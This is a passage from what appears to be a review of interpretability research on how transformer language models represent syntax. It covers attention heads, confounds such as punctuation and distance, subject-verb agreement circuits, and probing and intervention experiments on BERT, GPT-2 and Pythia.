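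The trees scored 6 to 13 points above the best of their simple baselines. For English, an encoder for translation into German reached an F1 of 32.8%, against 26.8% for a balanced tree and 22.3% for the same method on random weights. This F1 is more lenient than the one used elsewhere for the Penn Treebank, because it counts a phrase as correct if it doesn't cross any phrase in the reference tree. Mareček and Rosa also didn't compare the English trees with a right-branching tree, the simple baseline that is hardest to beat for English. The results show that training made the attention more phrase-like, but not how much of the pattern comes from punctuation.

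### Punctuation, separators and the first token

Punctuation is a serious confound because it often sits where a clause or sentence ends. A head that attends to the nearest comma can look as if it detects constituent boundaries, even if it encodes nothing else about grammar. In the cfg3 strings, by contrast, none of the three tokens reliably marks the end of a constituent.

Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT's deepest layers often attend heavily to periods and commas, while heads in the middle layers attend heavily to a special separator token that BERT's input format places after each piece of text. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the separators. If attention were spread evenly over the study's 128-token inputs, each token would get less than 1%.

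Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. In BERT's object head, for instance, objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also estimated that, from layer 5 upwards, small changes in attention to separators would have very little effect on BERT's predictions.

The way attention weights are computed helps explain this. A head's weights must sum to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses this problem in a simplified mathematical model of attention, where heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to attend to irrelevant ones. If the formula is changed so the weights can sum to less than 1, these heads attend less to irrelevant tokens.

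Surplus attention can also collect on the first token. In BERT, heads in the early layers often attend to the special token at the start of the input. In a left-to-right model, the first token is the only one that all the others can attend to, so it is a natural place for surplus attention to collect. This attention is unlikely to resemble a boundary link, but it can distort the measurements used to find one.

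### Correcting for distance in English

Allen-Zhu and Li's correction subtracts a head's average attention at the same distance. This matters in English because so many constituent ends are close together. In the example sentence, "guard" and "lost" are adjacent and both end constituents. If a head always gives 80% of its attention to the previous word, its attention from "lost" to "guard" looks like a strong boundary link until the correction reduces it to zero.

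Clark and colleagues found four attention heads in BERT-base that, on average, put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five that do the same for the next token.

None of the studies of natural text described above applied this correction to the ends of constituents. The fixed-offset baseline serves a similar purpose for dependency heads, but it is less thorough because it uses only the best distance for each relation and considers only which word gets the most attention. The correction covers every distance and uses the attention weights themselves, so it can detect a weak preference for constituent ends in an attention head that mostly attends elsewhere.

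Correcting for distance would still not separate boundary links from dependency links. For example, a head that follows relative clauses might give 50% of its attention from "lost" to "key", but only 5% on average to the word four positions back. The corrected value would be 45 percentage points, and the head would count as boundary-linking because both words end constituents. Only sentences in which the two patterns differ can show which one a head follows. In "the key to the cabinets opens the door", a subject head would link "opens" to "key", while a boundary-linking head would link "door" to "cabinets".

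Word class is another confound. In the relative-clause example, the words that end multi-word constituents are "key", "guard", "lost" and "door". Four of the other five words are "the" or "that". A head that does not attend to such words would seem to favour constituent ends, even after correction for distance. Voita and colleagues found a head of roughly this kind in the first layer of every translation model they studied. It attends to the rarest words in the sentence, which are seldom words like "the". Averaging over pairs matched for word class as well as distance would remove much of this effect.

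Attention to the first token can also bias the correction against long links. In a 20-word sentence, ten pairs of words are ten positions apart, and one of them includes the first word. If a head always gives 60% of its attention to the first word, that one pair adds 6 points to the average for all ten. At a distance of 18, there are only two pairs, so the first word adds 30 points. A real link between two other words that far apart could then be negative after the average is subtracted. The effect is much smaller in cfg3f strings because they are much longer. In English, it would be safer to leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights before computing the averages.

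### Removing heads from a trained model

A head's high accuracy on a relation doesn't show that the head is necessary. To find out which heads matter for translation, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each encoder head by an adjustable gate. They then continued training with a penalty for every open gate, so a gate stayed open only if its head improved translation enough to outweigh the penalty.

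With only 10 of its 48 encoder heads, the English–Russian model stayed within 0.15 points of the full model's BLEU score of about 30. BLEU measures overlap with human translations. With subtitles, which have shorter sentences, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points.

The heads that remained longest during pruning mostly had identifiable roles. Voita and colleagues called a head syntactic if it beat the fixed-offset baseline for a relation by at least 10%, and positional if it nearly always attended to the same relative position, usually a neighbouring word. When only 17 heads remained, the model still had heads for every identified role, including attending to rare words.

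This is good evidence that syntactic attention is useful for translation, but weaker evidence about what the original model relied on, because the remaining heads kept learning during pruning. Some positional heads took over syntactic roles as other heads were removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also cites work by Nam and colleagues that found heads can help or interfere with one another, so the effect of removing one may depend on the others.

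*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* disabled subject–verb heads in pretrained language models without letting the models adapt, so its mixed results aren't directly comparable.

### Changing attention during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested whether BERT needs syntactic attention to learn grammar. They objected that removing a component from a finished model can cause damage just because other components have become entangled with it. Removing the component also doesn't show whether the model needed it while learning. In the translation experiments, models trained from the start with only a few heads did worse than models pruned to the same number, which offers some support for distinguishing what a model needs during training from what it needs afterwards.

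Chen and colleagues first followed ordinary BERT models through training. The models' error dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, attention heads quickly began to match dependency links. Soon afterwards, accuracy rose on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs covering many points of English grammar. These changes came in the same order in three training runs with different random starting points.

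That order doesn't prove that one change caused the other, so they also trained models with an extra term in the loss:

```
loss = masked-word loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j)
```

The sum covers all pairs of words that an automatic parser joins with a dependency link, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between words i and j. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it.

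When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the sudden rise in BLiMP accuracy never occurred, and the model was worse at predicting masked words in the long run. Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training improved predictions early on but made them worse later. When they suppressed it for only the first 3,000 steps, the model did better than an ordinary BERT at 100,000 steps, though the advantage faded with longer training. They suggest that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the suppressed model began to learn at about 6,000 steps.

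The experiment is the strongest evidence here that attention between grammatically linked words matters for learning English grammar. It is not conclusive, because suppressing attention between a verb and its object also makes it harder for the model to use the object's meaning. Suppressing attention between unlinked words at the same distances would help show whether grammar is the reason for the damage.

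It also doesn't show whether dependency links or boundary links matter more. In the example sentence, the penalty would discourage seven of the eight boundary links along with the dependency links. A more specific penalty could target only the pairs where the two patterns differ, such as "door" and "lost".

### From BERT to left-to-right models

The grammar-trained models whose heads link constituent boundaries read strings from left to right, as current large language models do, but most of the detailed evidence on syntactic heads comes from BERT and translation encoders, which read in both directions. Of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 59% examined only models that read in both directions, 28% only left-to-right models, and 13% compared the two. The share of studies on left-to-right models has since grown. The agreement mechanism in Gemma 2B shows that a left-to-right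 model can have specific components for grammar, but it handles one grammatical relation and not constituent boundaries.

Flexible attention also seems to matter more for ordinary text than for cfg3. GPT_pos and GPT_uni, whose attention is the same for every string, did surprisingly well on cfg3, but Allen-Zhu and Li note that they perform much worse than the other versions when trained on text from Wikipedia and books. Flexible attention has many uses in real text besides syntax, such as finding an earlier mention of the same person, so this difference doesn't show that models use it to link constituent boundaries.

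Both kinds of model have specialised attention heads, including some that respond mainly to position. The grammar-trained models divide their syntactic attention by level in the tree, while BERT divides it by grammatical relation. The data may explain part of this difference. A cfg3 constituent has no main word, so a model trained on cfg3 has no dependency relations to learn. English has both main words and constituent boundaries, and an attention head could follow either.

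Two experiments would make the comparison fairer. One would apply the distance correction to a left-to-right model pretrained on English, using sentences whose constituents don't end in their main words and controlling for punctuation, word class and the first token. The other would train a model on a synthetic grammar in which the main words of constituents must agree with each other. If that model's attention heads linked those words instead of constituent ends, the boundary links in cfg3 models would look like an adaptation to their grammar rather than a general way for transformers to parse.

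## Does correct subject-verb agreement require a parse tree?

A model can predict "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" without a full parse tree. It needs some way to tell the subject from the other nouns, and information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers have traced in some detail how that information reaches the position where a pretrained model predicts the verb. They know much less about how the model identifies the subject, which is where a tree would help most.

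### From recurrent networks to current models

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, introduced the approach that most later agreement tests follow. LSTMs are recurrent networks, the usual kind of language model before transformers. A noun between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", is called an attractor because it can draw both people and models into errors. LSTMs learned a fair amount of grammar when trained to predict the verb's number, but made far more errors when trained only to predict the next word. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough.

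In natural sentences, a model can use meaning to choose the correct verb form. In *Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava and colleagues therefore tested recurrent networks on sentences that were grammatical but made no sense. In 2019, Goldberg found that BERT did well on both natural and nonsensical sentences, though BERT also sees the words after the verb, which may help.

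Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used a stricter score on Pythia, a family of open left-to-right models. Their sentence pairs differ only in the subject's number, as in "the guard near the doctors" and "the guards near the doctors", and the model has to get both right, so always answering "is" scores zero. The billion-parameter Pythia-1b scored 94.8% at the end of training, and ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter model had a median of 91.7%. The remaining errors came from attractors that differ in number from the subject, such as "doctors" after "guard". Both scores had been slightly higher after less than 2% of training, at 99.0% and 96.9%.

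Pythia-1b still favoured the right verb when the subject contained a clause, by about 74 to 1 after phrases like "the guard that the doctor liked", compared with 32 to 1 after prepositional phrases. But the noun inside the clause was always singular, and plural nouns there can interfere more with agreement. Results on deeper nesting depend on how the test is run. In Lampinen's 2024 experiments, Chinchilla, a large model from Google DeepMind, often failed on difficult nested sentences but did much better with a short prompt containing examples.

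### What each explanation predicts

If a model has a full parse tree, it can find the main noun of the subject and copy its number to the verb, whatever comes between them. More simply, a few attention heads might carry the subject's number to the verb without representing how the rest of the sentence fits together. Or the model may use surface rules, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun.

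The table applies three surface rules to sentences where they disagree:

| The model has read | Correct verb | Nearest noun | First noun | Latest noun not governed by a preposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the keys to the cabinet | are | is (wrong) | are | are |
| the key that the guards | need | need | needs (wrong) | need |
| the key that the guards near the gate | need | needs (wrong) | needs (wrong) | need |
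| the key that the guards near the gate need | opens | opens | opens | open (wrong) |

A tree gives the right answer in every row, and each surface rule fails at least once. In the last row, the nearest-noun rule is right only because "gate" is singular. A model could still get all four rows right by combining several surface rules, so testing more sentence types would rule out some combinations but not settle whether the model uses a tree.

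The number-signal explanation describes how information moves through the model but doesn't explain how the model chooses the noun. The model's accuracy on these sentences depends on what guides its attention heads. The explanation predicts that changing one signal will flip the verb in many types of sentence, with little effect on the model's other predictions. However, a model with a tree could produce the same result if it stored number in a noun phrase's label.

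Surface rules play a role early in training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size. At first, the models almost always preferred "is" to "are", because "is" is more common. Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose after "the athletes near the bikes" but fell after "the athlete near the bikes", and the average did not show these two large changes. Accuracy improved on every type of sentence only later in training.

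With verbs such as "know" and "knows", the models started with the plural instead, again the more common form. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models may be gradually learning to use longer stretches of context, but leave open whether the models end up with a general rule or a better set of shortcuts.

### Neurons for near and distant subjects

To find out what happens inside the model, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, first measured how strongly models prefer the right verb. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence types and tested five sizes of GPT-2, along with two other transformers. Their measure, the total effect, compares the prompt with a copy in which the subject has the opposite number:

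```
total effect = (odds for the singular subject) × (odds for the plural subject) − 1
```

The odds are the probability of the correct verb form divided by that of the incorrect form. If the odds are 40 to 1 in both prompts, the total effect is 1,599. When the subject was directly next to the verb, GPT-2's average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size. It was near zero in models with random weights.

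Adverbs between the subject and verb, as in "the father openly and deliberately avoids", strengthened the preference, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming. Prepositional phrases and relative clauses weakened it. Two adverbs joined by "and" put the verb as far from the subject as a prepositional phrase does, so the type of intervening material matters more than the number of words. A rule based only on a fixed window of words would not explain this.

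Finlayson and colleagues then ran the original prompt while changing one neuron at a time to the value it would have had if the subject had the opposite grammatical number, and measured how far the verb preference shifted. When the subject was next to the verb, the effect of the most influential neurons kept growing towards the top layers of GPT-2. When other words separated them, the effect peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. A single adverb between subject and verb was enough to produce this second pattern. The researchers interpret the difference as evidence of two mechanisms, one for each case.

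The difference may partly come from whether the subject's number has to move to another word. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last word in its input. After "the athlete", that word is the subject itself, so the number doesn't have to move. After "the athlete gently", attention has to carry the number to "gently", and once it has, a change at "athlete" can no longer affect the verb. This would explain the fall to zero if the neurons were changed at the subject's position.

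This can't be the whole explanation, because *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) also found two patterns in BERT, which predicts a hidden verb from a separate mask token even when the subject is adjacent. XLNet showed only one pattern in the earlier study. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that training on shuffled word orders discouraged it from treating adjacent subjects differently.

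Mueller and colleagues studied XGLM, a multilingual left-to-right model with 564 million parameters, and several versions of BERT. They used up to 200 sentences of each type in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. As a control, they looked for neurons that respond to common word pairs such as "police officer". In English, almost none of the 30 most important agreement neurons were also word-pair neurons, but different types of agreement sentence shared a substantial number of agreement neurons. These neurons therefore do more than record which words often occur together. XGLM also used many of the same agreement neurons across languages, while multilingual BERT shared far fewer.

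### A direction for singular and plural

Several neurons can jointly encode one property, so later studies looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates singular from plural subjects. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that changing such a linear encoding in BERT had predictable effects on how the model conjugated verbs. The encoding was at the subject's position in the first layer, spread over several words in the middle layers, and at the verb's position by the last layer.

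In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced a similar signal through Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They also used an activation direction found in English to switch the model's Spanish verbs between singular and plural. To trace the signal, they used activation patching, which compares two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The experimenter runs the model on one sentence, replaces one component's activations with those from the other sentence, and measures how much the verb prediction changes.

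In sentences with a relative clause after the subject, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect of any attention head. Its output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Neurons in the same and later layers used this output to favour particular verbs. One neuron promoted "are" and "were" when its activation was positive, and "is" and "has" when it was negative.

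Adding or subtracting the English direction at this head flipped the Spanish verbs between singular and plural, but the model's other likely next words mostly stayed the same. This suggests that the change affected grammatical number and not the whole analysis of the sentence. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the same kind of change greatly weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb, but fully reversed it only for plural subjects.

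The main head in Gemma 2B attended broadly to the context, while a second, less influential head focused on the subject noun. Patching also showed that, by the middle layers, the word "that" and the verb inside the relative clause contained information from the subject. The subject's number may therefore reach the main verb partly through copies at other words.

### How small can an agreement circuit be?

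A circuit is a set of components that together account for most of some behaviour. Yao and colleagues found a circuit for agreement in Pythia-1b with only 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons act at the subject, the head carries the number to the word before the verb, and eight more neurons raise or lower the probability of different verb forms. (The head happens to be head 7 in layer 13, as in Gemma 2B, but the two models number their heads independently and the match is a coincidence.)

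The agreement gap measures the effect as the average log odds in favour of the right verb. For subjects followed by a prepositional phrase, the gap was 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced it to 0.76, removing 78% of the preference. Replacing them with activations from the sentence with the opposite subject moved it to −2.29, 83% of the way to a complete reversal. Doing the same to the head and all the neurons in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, increased the reversal only slightly, to 88%.

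The circuit also worked on sentences that Yao and colleagues had not used to find it. The swap went 80% to 89% of the way to a reversal for subjects with relative clauses, and 82% of the way for sentences from Wikipedia. Activations from sentences with relative clauses could also control the verb in sentences with prepositional phrases. A single direction in the head's output accounted for nearly all of the head's effect.

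The swap went only 42% of the way when an adverb came before the verb, as in "the guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons near the verb are specific to predictions made right after a noun phrase. The model still strongly preferred the right verb in these sentences, so it must also have other ways of making the verb agree.

The components responsible for agreement also change during training. Early on, two other heads in Pythia-1b carried most of the number information, and producing half of the full effect took about 555 neurons at the subject, compared with 31 at the end. In six of the ten runs of the smaller model, the most important head changed after agreement was already accurate. Similar behaviour can therefore come from different components, even in the same model at different times.

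Marks and colleagues built agreement circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that re-express a model's activations as many features, few of which are active at once. The circuits for Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B had fewer than 250 components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, varying how common the nouns were and which examples the search used. On average, the circuits kept about 90% or more of the original model's accuracy, even though their connections differed. Much of the difference appeared even when the nouns were equally common, so which components a circuit contains depends partly on the search.

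### Is number shared more widely than syntax?

Models also use some of the same components for agreement in many languages. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in six models from five families, covering 29 languages. The models relied on similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject, and English resembled those languages more in the third person singular, where its verbs change too. But the models only had to conjugate a verb after a pronoun, with no other noun to cause confusion. The results are good evidence for shared machinery that produces verb forms, but little evidence about how models find the subject in a complex sentence.

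Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 points of English grammar in BLiMP, they found the 1% of hidden-state coordinates that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for a random 1%. The average drop ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points across models.

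Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of these coordinates, while agreement and other grammatical phenomena shared 6% to 8%. One kind was agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "these keys", which often requires looking only one word ahead. A shared representation of singular and plural would explain this overlap more directly than a shared parse tree. But the coordinates might also respond to agreement errors, because the method selected them by comparing correct sentences with incorrect ones.

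### What a number signal shares with a merge

The agreement circuits have something in common with the merge step of a dynamic-programming parser. A left-to-right model must have the subject's number before it reaches the verb. After "the key to the cabinets", the most direct way to get that number is to attend from "cabinets" to "key". "Key" ends the constituent "the key", and "cabinets" ends "to the cabinets". A parser that joined those constituents at "cabinets" would need the same link. If it had separate symbols for singular and plural noun phrases, its record of the merged phrase would also contain the subject's number.

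The 18-neuron circuit could be a small part of a parser, or it could equally be a head that finds the subject and copies its number. The two explanations predict the same link in such short sentences, but different links in "the guard near the doors who smiled", where "who smiled" describes the guard. A parser would join "the guard near the doors" to "who smiled", so at "smiled" it would read the record stored at "doors", the end of the first part. A head that finds the subject would read from "guard" instead. Patching what the head receives from "doors" and from "guard" separately would show which link matters.

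Yao and colleagues did this kind of patching on simpler sentences. By the end of training, the head got most of its number information from the subject, but the path from the preposition still had about half as much effect as the path from the subject. A preposition such as "near" doesn't end any constituent that contains the subject, so merging at constituent ends would not put the number there. A parser that tracks which symbols can come next might still use a copy of the number at that position. The copy is therefore evidence against the simplest version of merging, but not against every kind of parser.

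The circuit also omits most of the process that identifies the subject. Its ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. They would presumably respond to "doctors" as well as "guards", so something else must direct the head to the right noun. In all of Yao and colleagues' test sentences, including those that start with a phrase like "At the office", a model could find the subject by taking the first noun not governed by a preposition. That rule requires some information about structure, but far less than a parse tree contains.

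The rule fails on "the key that the guards near the gate need opens the door". At "gate", the model has to use the number of "guards" to predict the next verb, and one word later it has to use the number of "key". A number signal can handle both verbs because each noun's number remains available at that noun, but the head has to stop using "guards" once that noun has its verb. A parser would do this using its record that the relative clause is complete. Yao and colleagues tested their circuit only on main verbs, so it's unknown whether the same head also handles the inner verb, or what would make it switch from one noun to the other.

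## Do pretrained models use the structure that probes find?

BERT uses some of the syntactic structure that probes find. If researchers alter its hidden states so that a verb seems to be inside a relative clause, BERT more often makes the verb agree with the noun inside that clause. Moving the hidden states towards a different parse tree can also change which words BERT predicts. But these effects depend on the layer, the probe and the task, and the most detailed evidence comes from BERT and its variants. Across a wider range of models, probe scores do not predict performance on grammar tests well.

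A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so researchers test for use by changing the hidden states and looking at the output. The agreement experiments did this for singular and plural, and other researchers have done it for grammatical roles, clause boundaries and whole trees.

### Erasing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased one property at a time from BERT-base's hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then removed the directions it relied on. (If the classifier used only the first number in the hidden state, this would set that number to zero.) A new classifier could often still find the property in other directions, so they repeated this until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

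Removing any directions from a hidden state can lower BERT's accuracy, so they also tested removing the same number of random directions. As a second control, they gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final prediction step. If accuracy did not recover, the procedure had erased other information besides the label.

The table gives their results for masked words in per cent. Before any erasure, BERT predicted 57% to 58% of these words correctly.

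| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The dependency result does not show whether the model uses dependency labels, which give a word's role, such as subject or object. Erasing all 41 labels took 820 removals in a space of only 768 dimensions. This left nothing useful, so random removals did just as much harm.

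By contrast, erasing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by only 1.5 points, even though the probe found phrase ends fairly well. In a second experiment, where BERT could see the word it had to predict, erasing them raised accuracy slightly. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT does not use phrase boundaries when it predicts words.

That would be an important difference from grammar-trained models, which record constituents at or near their ends. But these results are for BERT's last layer, where the model only has to choose a word. If BERT used a phrase boundary to work out which noun was the subject, it would have done so several layers earlier. Elazar and colleagues suggest this explanation, and their tests on earlier layers offer some support. For masked words, erasing phrase ends did the most harm at layer 6 of 12, and erasing phrase starts did the most harm at layers 5 and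 7, though the harm from erasing starts was small.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the study with gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average hidden state of all other words to the average for words with that label. LEACE provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the labels. For dependency labels, each method removed 41 directions, while the original method removed 779.

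The next table shows word accuracy after erasing each property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. BERT's input was unmasked, and its accuracy before any erasure was 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
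| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random removals lowered accuracy more than erasing dependency labels did. With the gentler methods, random removals had almost no effect, while erasing the labels lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. BERT therefore seems to use information about grammatical roles, but most of the 87-point drop that Elazar and colleagues found in this setting came from damage to other information.

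Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries. Their results also concern grammatical labels, such as "subject", rather than the links between words. Labeling "key" as a subject does not identify which verb it is the subject of.

### Flipping a clause boundary

Erasing a property shows whether a model needs it, but not whether the model uses it as the grammar requires. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a method called AlterRep, which reverses a property instead of erasing it.

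Their test sentences were like "the skater the officers love ____ happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should be "is", to agree with "skater". If BERT treated the verb as part of the clause, it should lean towards "are", to agree with "officers".

Ravfogel and colleagues first trained eight linear classifiers, one after another, to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Each classifier gave one direction in the space of hidden states. They then changed the hidden state at the missing verb along these eight directions and left the rest alone:

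```
inside:   h⁺ = h_rest + 4 · Σ_k |c_k| · w_k
outside:  h⁻ = h_rest − 4 · Σ_k |c_k| · w_k
```

Here w_k is the k-th direction, which points towards words inside relative clauses, c_k is how far the original hidden state extends along it, and h_rest is the rest of that state. For example, if c_k is −0.5, the classifier places the verb outside the clause. The "inside" version changes c_k to +2, and the "outside" version changes it to −2.

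The classifiers' training sentences used only past-tense verbs, so the verb forms did not show whether the subject was singular or plural. The training data also contained matched sentences without relative clauses, so the classifiers had to distinguish "the book" in "my cousin that liked the book hated movies" from the same words in "my cousin liked the book and hated movies".

Before any change, BERT-base gave the wrong verb form an average probability of 8% in sentences where the two nouns differed in number, counting only "is" and "are". The "inside" change raised this probability by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7 of 12. The "outside" change lowered it by at most 2 points, with overlapping error bars, but BERT usually had the verb right already, which left little room for improvement. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the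 "outside" change lowered the error by up to 16 points.

That last figure alone would be weak evidence, because anything that made BERT less certain would reduce errors where it had been confidently wrong. But greater uncertainty should also cause errors in sentences where both nouns have the same number or there is no relative clause, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no significant change in those sentences. Changes along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern.

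The directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly. BERT therefore seems to share some information about clause boundaries between "that the employee welcomed" and "that was welcomed by the employee". The predicted effects appeared only in the middle layers, although probes could detect the boundaries in every layer. BERT-large gave similar results. In three smaller versions of BERT, only the "inside" change had a clear effect, and the smallest version, with two layers, showed no reliable effect.

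These results help explain what makes a model stop using the noun inside a clause once the clause ends, a question that the work on agreement circuits left open. In BERT, a signal for whether a word is inside or outside the clause affects which noun the model makes the verb agree with. This doesn't show that BERT uses a full parse tree, because a yes-or-no signal can't distinguish one relative clause from another nested inside it. Ravfogel and colleagues excluded nested clauses and suggested that future work could replace the signal with a count of how deeply a word is nested.

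### Moving hidden states towards another parse

A more ambitious intervention changes the whole tree. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) uses sentences with two possible parses, where the missing word depends on the parse. One example is "the woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling". If "the boy and the dog" is a single phrase, both were falling, and the missing word should be "were". If "and" joins two clauses, the woman saw the boy and only the dog was falling, so the missing word should be "was".

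The distances between words differ in the two trees. In the Universal Dependencies scheme, they would be:

| Word pair | Steps when both were falling | Steps when only the dog was falling |
|---|---|---|
| boy, dog | 1 | 3 |
| dog, falling | 2 | 1 |
| boy, falling | 1 | 2 |
| saw, boy | 2 | 1 |

The experiment starts with a probe that predicts such distances from hidden states at one layer of BERT-large. The experimenter runs the sentence through BERT up to that layer, chooses one of the two trees, and measures how far the probe's distances are from those in the tree. The same kind of optimisation used to train the probe then reduces this error by adjusting the hidden states in many small steps, while the probe stays fixed. To match the first tree, for example, it has to reduce the distance the probe predicts between "boy" and "dog". The altered hidden states then pass through the rest of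 BERT, which predicts the missing word.

If BERT uses these distances, the first tree should make "were" and "are" more likely, and the second should make "was" and "is" more likely. Tucker and colleagues found this pattern with distance probes. When they used their most effective probe, which had three layers, to move the hidden states towards the first tree, the probability of plural verbs rose significantly at several layers, including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, the first tree raised that probability significantly more than the second did.

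BERT showed a similar effect in "when the dog scratched the vet ____ ran". If "the vet" is the subject of "ran", an adverb such as "immediately" fits the gap. If "the vet" is the object of "scratched", "ran" still needs a subject, such as "she". The tree for each reading shifted BERT's predictions towards the words that fit that reading.

Two other experiments failed. Probes for depth, the number of steps from each word to the root, had no consistent effect on predictions. This may be partly because depth describes a tree less fully. In the sentence about the boy and the dog, the two parses put "boy" and "dog" at different depths, but the depths alone don't show which noun is the subject of "falling".

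The method also had small, inconsistent effects on a version of BERT trained further to answer questions. For example, the researchers gave the model the sentence "the girl saw the boy with the telescope" and asked who had the telescope. The answer depended more on which layer they altered than on which parse they chose, even though probes could read syntax from this model well.

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to GPT-2, which reads left to right and so has to deal with unfinished sentences. One of its examples begins "even though the band left the party". If "the party" is the object of "left", the next words should start a new clause, such as "the crowd stayed". If "the party" is the subject of the next clause, a verb should follow, as in "went on".

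Eisape and colleagues use probes that imitate a parser with a stack of unfinished pieces. At each step, the parser either links the top two pieces, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. After "party", it can link "party" to "left" as its object, or keep the two apart in case a verb follows. Moving GPT-2's hidden states towards the first option should make a new subject more likely, and moving them towards the second should make "went" more likely. Eisape and colleagues report that they could steer GPT-2's behaviour by altering its hidden states with the probes.

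They also found how a tree read from GPT-2 can change after the model has computed the earlier hidden states. An ordinary structural probe first linked "party" to "left". When "went" arrived, its hidden state was closer to "party" than that of "left" was. The shortest set of links then joined "party" to "went", which is the correct parse, although the distance between "left" and "party" had not changed. A left-to-right model can therefore revise some links by where it places the next word's hidden state.

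The probe that parsed best used a stack and a small neural network, and it beat a stack-based probe that relied on tree distances. Eisape and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's representation of syntax may be closer to a stack than to a geometry of distances. The comparison is not conclusive, because the neural network could fit many more patterns than the distance-based probe. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses the same neural-network probe on Pythia-70m, a small left-to-right model.

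### When a model stores information twice

Another possible explanation for the failure with the question-answering model is that the model stores the same syntactic information in several places, and the probe learned to read a copy that the model does not use.

Suppose a hidden state contains the numbers (1, 1), and each 1 means that "boy" and "dog" form a single phrase. The model's later layers use only the first number, while the probe uses only the second. An intervention guided by the probe would change the state to (1, 0). The probe would then output a different parse, but the model's answer would stay the same, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model does not use syntax.

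Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, first checked whether BERT stores syntax redundantly. They split each hidden state of 768 numbers in half and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the tree. For ordinary BERT, the halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), and the full state contained 2.7. If the halves had held entirely separate information, the full state would have contained 4.8.

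Their solution is the dropout probe. Each training step hides a random subset of the inputs from the probe, so it can't rely on a single copy. In the example, the probe would learn to use both numbers, and an intervention would change the state to (0, 0).

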